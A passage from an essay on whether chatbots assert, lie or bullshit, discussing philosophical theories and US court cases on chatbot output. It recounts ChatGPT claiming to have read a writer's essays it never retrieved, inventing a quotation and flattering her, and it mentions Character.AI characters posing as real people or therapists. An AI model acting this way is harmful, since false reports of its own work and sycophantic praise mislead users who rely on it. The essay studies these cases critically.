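The second condition is harder to apply. Users can scold a chatbot or cancel their subscriptions, but the scolding usually has no effect beyond the conversation, and the developer loses the money. Requiring that a sanction hurt would be too strict, because companies make assertions and feel no pain when fined. It seems more important that the sanction falls on the speaker and makes it more careful. Suppose an agent works with the same team for months, loses access to a database after filing a false report, records this and from then on checks its reports twice. It would come much closer to meeting the condition than a chatbot that starts afresh with every user.

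Leighton would probably still not count the agent that checks its reports twice as a full speaker. Leighton distinguishes *norm-sensitivity*, the capacity to track the norms of a language and adapt to them, from *norm-responsibility*, the capacity to own one's commitments and answer for them. In Leighton's view, models have plenty of norm-sensitivity but no norm-responsibility, and confusing the two would let developers and deployers avoid answering for the harm their systems do. The agent might be only norm-sensitive, but it is hard to say what further behaviour would show norm-responsibility. Without an answer, Leighton's distinction cannot be applied to anything besides people.

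*Chatting with Bots* takes an intermediate position. People who complain that a chatbot "hallucinates" presuppose that some of its outputs present things as facts, while others, such as the stories it writes on request, don't. The paper therefore places chatbots in a category of *proto-assertion*, without concluding that they are full speakers. Adults correct small children and ask them how they know something long before holding them to their word, which makes such a category plausible. If assertion develops gradually in children, there may be no sharp answer to whether machines assert.

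### Does assertion take respect for the listener?

The philosopher Bernard Williams wrote in 1973 that the concept of assertion is tied to deciding to say something, which may or may not match what one believes. If models can't make decisions, it seems to follow that they can't assert. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, thinks this argument achieves too little. A defender of chatbots could call their output "quasi-assertion" and say it passes on knowledge the same way assertion does. For example, travellers learn of a gate change from an airport announcement whether an employee or a computer makes it.

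Almotahari therefore looks for a difference in how the knowledge is passed on, and finds it in *discursive respect*. A speaker has this if they are disposed to take their partner's goal in the conversation properly into account when deciding what to say, and to act accordingly. It doesn't require admiration, just as a boxer can respect an opponent's left hook without admiring the opponent. The argument runs:

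1. Cooperative speakers must have discursive respect.
2. Present-day models can't have it.
3. So they can't speak cooperatively.
4. To assert, one must be able to pass on knowledge in the way that the best human assertions do.
5. Being able to do that requires being able to speak cooperatively.
6. So present-day models can't assert.

Premise 2 is surprising, because chatbots seem to do little besides take account of what the user wants. Almotahari defends it on moral grounds. In a project that depends on cooperation, a party that benefits from the other's respect without returning it is "mooching". So if models had discursive respect for us, we would owe them respect in return. Almotahari holds that we owe them none, and concludes that they have no discursive respect for us.

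This assumes that whatever has the disposition can also be wronged. Almotahari says that mooching can be unfair even if it doesn't interfere with the other party's goals, but it still has to be unfair to somebody. A system might satisfy the definition by weighing a user's goals properly, yet have no claim to fair treatment, in which case we would owe it nothing. Almotahari could answer that a model doesn't deliberate, so the definition doesn't apply to it. But that would be a claim about the model's mind, much like the claim about decisions that Williams's argument began with, and it would need the same kind of evidence.

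If the argument succeeds, it also rules out lying by chatbots. Almotahari holds that speech can be uncooperative only against a background of cooperation, and that a liar is someone who could have cooperated. People would then learn from chatbots as they learn from a clock, which indicates the time without telling anyone anything.

### Make-believe and speaking by proxy

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, begins from a conflict he calls the Problem of Bot Speech. People get knowledge from chatbots, yet nearly every major theory of what gives words their meaning implies that chatbot output is meaningless. Some theories require the right causal chain between a word and a thing, some require communicative intentions, and others require the speaker to follow conventions. On one view, following a convention requires having an alternative. Driving on the left is a convention because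 people could drive on the right, whereas a heart doesn't follow a convention when it pumps blood. Williams similarly held that only someone who could choose to speak insincerely can speak sincerely.

Mallory accepts that the output is literally meaningless and argues that users engage in make-believe, an idea close to Hattiangadi and Schoubye's ersatz meaning. Make-believe can use real objects as props, as when children pretend that the floor is lava, and people sometimes use it to learn about the prop itself. Someone told that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot learns where it is by imagining Italy as a boot. In the same way, a user who asks Apple's assistant Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso can learn that it is Ouagadougou by imagining that Siri has told them so. On this account, a chatbot asserts things only within the make-believe.

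Mallory's account works best for users who know they are talking to a program. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's remarks into questions. His secretary had watched him build it, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum thought that programs like this induced delusions in normal people. Mallory replies that she may have been caught up in a game, as people are when they cry at a play. He accepts that some users are deluded, and his theory implies that they have mistaken a prop for a speaker.

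A person or organization might also assert something through a model. Butlin and Viebahn point out that people can use AI systems to generate *proxy assertions*. A press secretary's statement commits the minister even if the minister never saw the wording. Likewise, if an airline's chatbot produces a message that a passenger's ticket is refundable, it is natural to say that the airline told her so. The airline also has roughly the intention that a Gricean would look for, since it wants customers to rely on its chatbot's answers about tickets, although it had no intention about this particular ticket.

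The proxy view fits general-purpose chatbots less well. OpenAI doesn't vouch for everything ChatGPT writes about French novelists, and it warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes. The view also makes the word "I" hard to interpret. When ChatGPT writes "I have read your essay", it would be odd to take this as a claim that OpenAI has read it.

### Did ChatGPT lie to Amanda Guinzburg?

Stone and Stojnić recount an exchange between ChatGPT and Amanda Guinzburg, a writer who wanted help choosing essays for a literary agent. When she asked how it would know which ones were strongest, it answered that it would read them as an editor or agent would. She then sent a link to an essay on the publishing site Medium. Without retrieving the text, ChatGPT called the piece stunning and praised her emotional clarity.

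Guinzburg eventually grew suspicious, because its response to one essay hadn't mentioned Madonna or Instagram. She asked whether it was really reading the essays. "I am actually reading them—every word," it replied, and quoted a phrase about Instagram that she hadn't written. When she objected, it told her that she was right to be frustrated. It said that Substack restricted access and that it had never seen the references she mentioned. It also said that it could usually read posts on Medium, but it hadn't read those either.

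There are several things one could accuse ChatGPT of here, and they require different things of it.

| Verdict | What it takes | Intention needed |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence was false | Words with a content that doesn't fit the facts | None, according to Stone and Stojnić |
| It was a false assertion | Putting the content forward as true | A communicative intention on Gricean theories; none on Butlin and Viebahn's |
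| It was a lie | Asserting something while believing it false | An everyday intention to say it and, on most accounts, to have it believed |
| It was deliberately misleading | Aiming to give someone a false belief | An everyday intention, which can stay hidden |

The first verdict is easy to defend. ChatGPT had no text to process, so the sentence was false even if processing a text counts as "reading" it. Guinzburg's question also made clear what "them" referred to.

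"It's a stunning piece" is different because it may well be true, but anyone who says it gives the impression of having read the piece. Stone and Stojnić note that words like "stunning" normally express the speaker's own taste and require first-hand acquaintance with the thing described. So the praise could mislead Guinzburg without being false, and without ChatGPT intending anything, just as a signpost turned by the wind misleads walkers.

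Whether ChatGPT made a false *assertion* depends on the theory. On Butlin and Viebahn's theory it didn't, because Guinzburg couldn't sanction it in the relevant sense, though she tried. Mallory would say that Guinzburg had been using an unreliable prop. That is a fair description of what went wrong with the advice, but she wasn't pretending when she asked whether ChatGPT was really reading her essays, because she wanted to know the answer.

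A lie also needs intentionality, since ChatGPT would have had to represent that it hadn't read the essays. Its later admission doesn't prove that this information was available all along, because the admission contained a new falsehood about Medium, and Stone and Stojnić have another explanation for the whole conversation. Chatbots tend towards *sycophancy*: their replies follow what the user seems to want or expect, even when this makes them less accurate. Guinzburg seemed to want first an attentive reader and later a confession, and ChatGPT provided both. But a cornered liar might also confess to only half of what he had done, so the replies don't settle whether ChatGPT lied.

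An experiment could have helped show whether the model was lying to Guinzburg. Researchers could copy the conversation up to just before the false claim and ask a neutral question instead, such as whether the link had returned any text. If the model reliably answered no, then it had the information and wrote the opposite when it wrote to Guinzburg that it was reading every word. Researchers would still need to find out whether a record that the text was missing was active when the model wrote the false sentence. If the model instead answered that the text had arrived and invented a word count, it more likely had no usable record of what it had read, in which case it was not lying. Unlike the TaskRabbit case, the Guinzburg exchange includes no written reasoning that might reveal an aim.

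### Is it bullshit?

Some philosophers think "lie" and "hallucination" are both the wrong words. In *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater borrow the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshitting. For Frankfurt, a liar cares about the truth because he wants to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true and hides his indifference.

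Hicks, Humphries and Slater distinguish two kinds of bullshit. *Soft* bullshit is speech produced with indifference to its truth but without any intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. *Hard* bullshit adds that intention. They argue that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit, because it is built to produce text that looks like human writing, not to convey truths. They think that if ChatGPT has intentions, its imitation of a human speaker may make its output hard bullshit.

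Hard bullshit involves an ordinary intention that has to stay hidden, so the intention isn't communicative in Grice's sense. Soft bullshit requires no intention, which makes the charge easy to bring but rather weak. A thermometer has no attitude to the truth either, yet nobody calls a correct reading bullshit. For the charge to be informative, indifference has to mean something stronger and testable, namely that whether a statement is true, or whether the system has any basis for it, makes little difference to whether the system produces it.

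The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and measures how often they guess instead of admitting that they don't know. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. In the firm's published results, some models guess on more than half of these questions, while others seldom guess.

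Developers first trained all of these models to predict text, yet some of them usually hold back when they don't know the answer. Their answers must therefore depend on something that correlates with whether they know. If this training were enough to make a model indifferent to truth, we would expect all of them to bluff most of the time. So the soft version of the charge is wrong as a claim about language models in general. It has more force against a model that guesses on most such questions, though even that model holds back on the rest.

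A model can give a wrong answer without guessing if it has a false record of a fact and reports it faithfully, as an honest person with a bad memory would. A low rate is good evidence that a model's answers are sensitive to what it knows, but not that it has honest aims. A student who cares only about marks may leave blanks because wrong answers lose marks. The test also doesn't cover what models say about text they have just read, so a model that rarely invents dates might still flatter a writer about her essay.

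The rates are not evidence for or against hard bullshit. Showing hard bullshit would require finding a model that pursued a goal other than informing its user, such as a good score, and that also tried to hide this from the user.

### Is chatbot output speech in law?

An American court considered a related question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Character Technologies runs Character.AI, a service on which people talk to artificial characters. Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google after her son Sewell, who had long conversations with these characters, died by suicide. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the characters' output was speech and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech therefore barred all of her claims.

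In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway ruled that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But it still had to show that the output was speech, and she was "not prepared" to hold that it was at that stage. The defendants had compared the characters to those in video games and to people on social media, but in her view they had not explained why words that a language model strings together are speech.

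Garcia's lawyers wanted the court to require an intention to express something. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, supported Garcia with a brief arguing that a model's output lacks human intent and expressive purpose. The defendants replied that this requirement belongs to a test for conduct, such as burning a flag, and doesn't apply to words. Conway agreed that the requirement came from that test. But she reasoned that the test exists to determine whether conduct is enough like speech, so speech must be expressive too, and the court had to decide whether the characters' output was expressive.

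Conway looked for guidance in Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media. If a platform writes an algorithm to remove posts that support a certain position, Barrett wrote, the algorithm carries out the platform's own choice. But if the owners tell an AI tool to remove whatever is "hateful" and leave a language model to determine what that covers, it is less clear that any human being has chosen to reject a particular message. Conway thought the characters' output looked more like the second case.

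She was thus looking for a human intention. She noted that a chatbot is not a "person" with constitutional rights, and she didn't ask whether the model intended anything. She faced the difficulty that Stone and Stojnić raise about engineers, none of whom chose the particular words of a chatbot's reply. The order also uses "expressive" to cover two notions. One is communicating ideas, which a text might do for its readers simply because of what its words mean. The other, found in Barrett's example, is somebody's choice to convey or exclude a message, which is closer to a communicative intention. A later court could find that the output is expressive in the first sense but not the second, and would then have to decide which one the First Amendment protects.

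Judge Conway handled deception in a similar way. Garcia alleged that many of the characters insisted they were real people, and that some presented themselves as psychologists or therapists. Conway let a claim of deceptive business practices proceed against those who developed and promoted the characters, without having to decide whether a character can lie. She also let claims about defects in the app's design proceed, treating Character.AI as a product for that purpose, except to the extent that the claims arose from ideas or expressions in the app.

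*The Listener's First Amendment* reports that the case settled in January 2026, so no appellate court has reviewed the ruling. The ruling stands, but the judge only declined to decide early in the case whether chatbot output is speech. She did not find that it isn't.

Another court treated such output much as it would treat a publisher's words. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT invented an account that named him as an embezzler. In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI. She found that the statement had no defamatory meaning, that Walters could show neither negligence nor "actual malice", and that he could recover no damages. Actual malice means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. This resembles the state of mind of a liar or a bullshitter, but the court looked for it in OpenAI rather than in ChatGPT.

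The First Amendment question has since come up again. According to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, a woman whose husband died in a shooting at Florida State University says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it, and has argued in federal court that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI.
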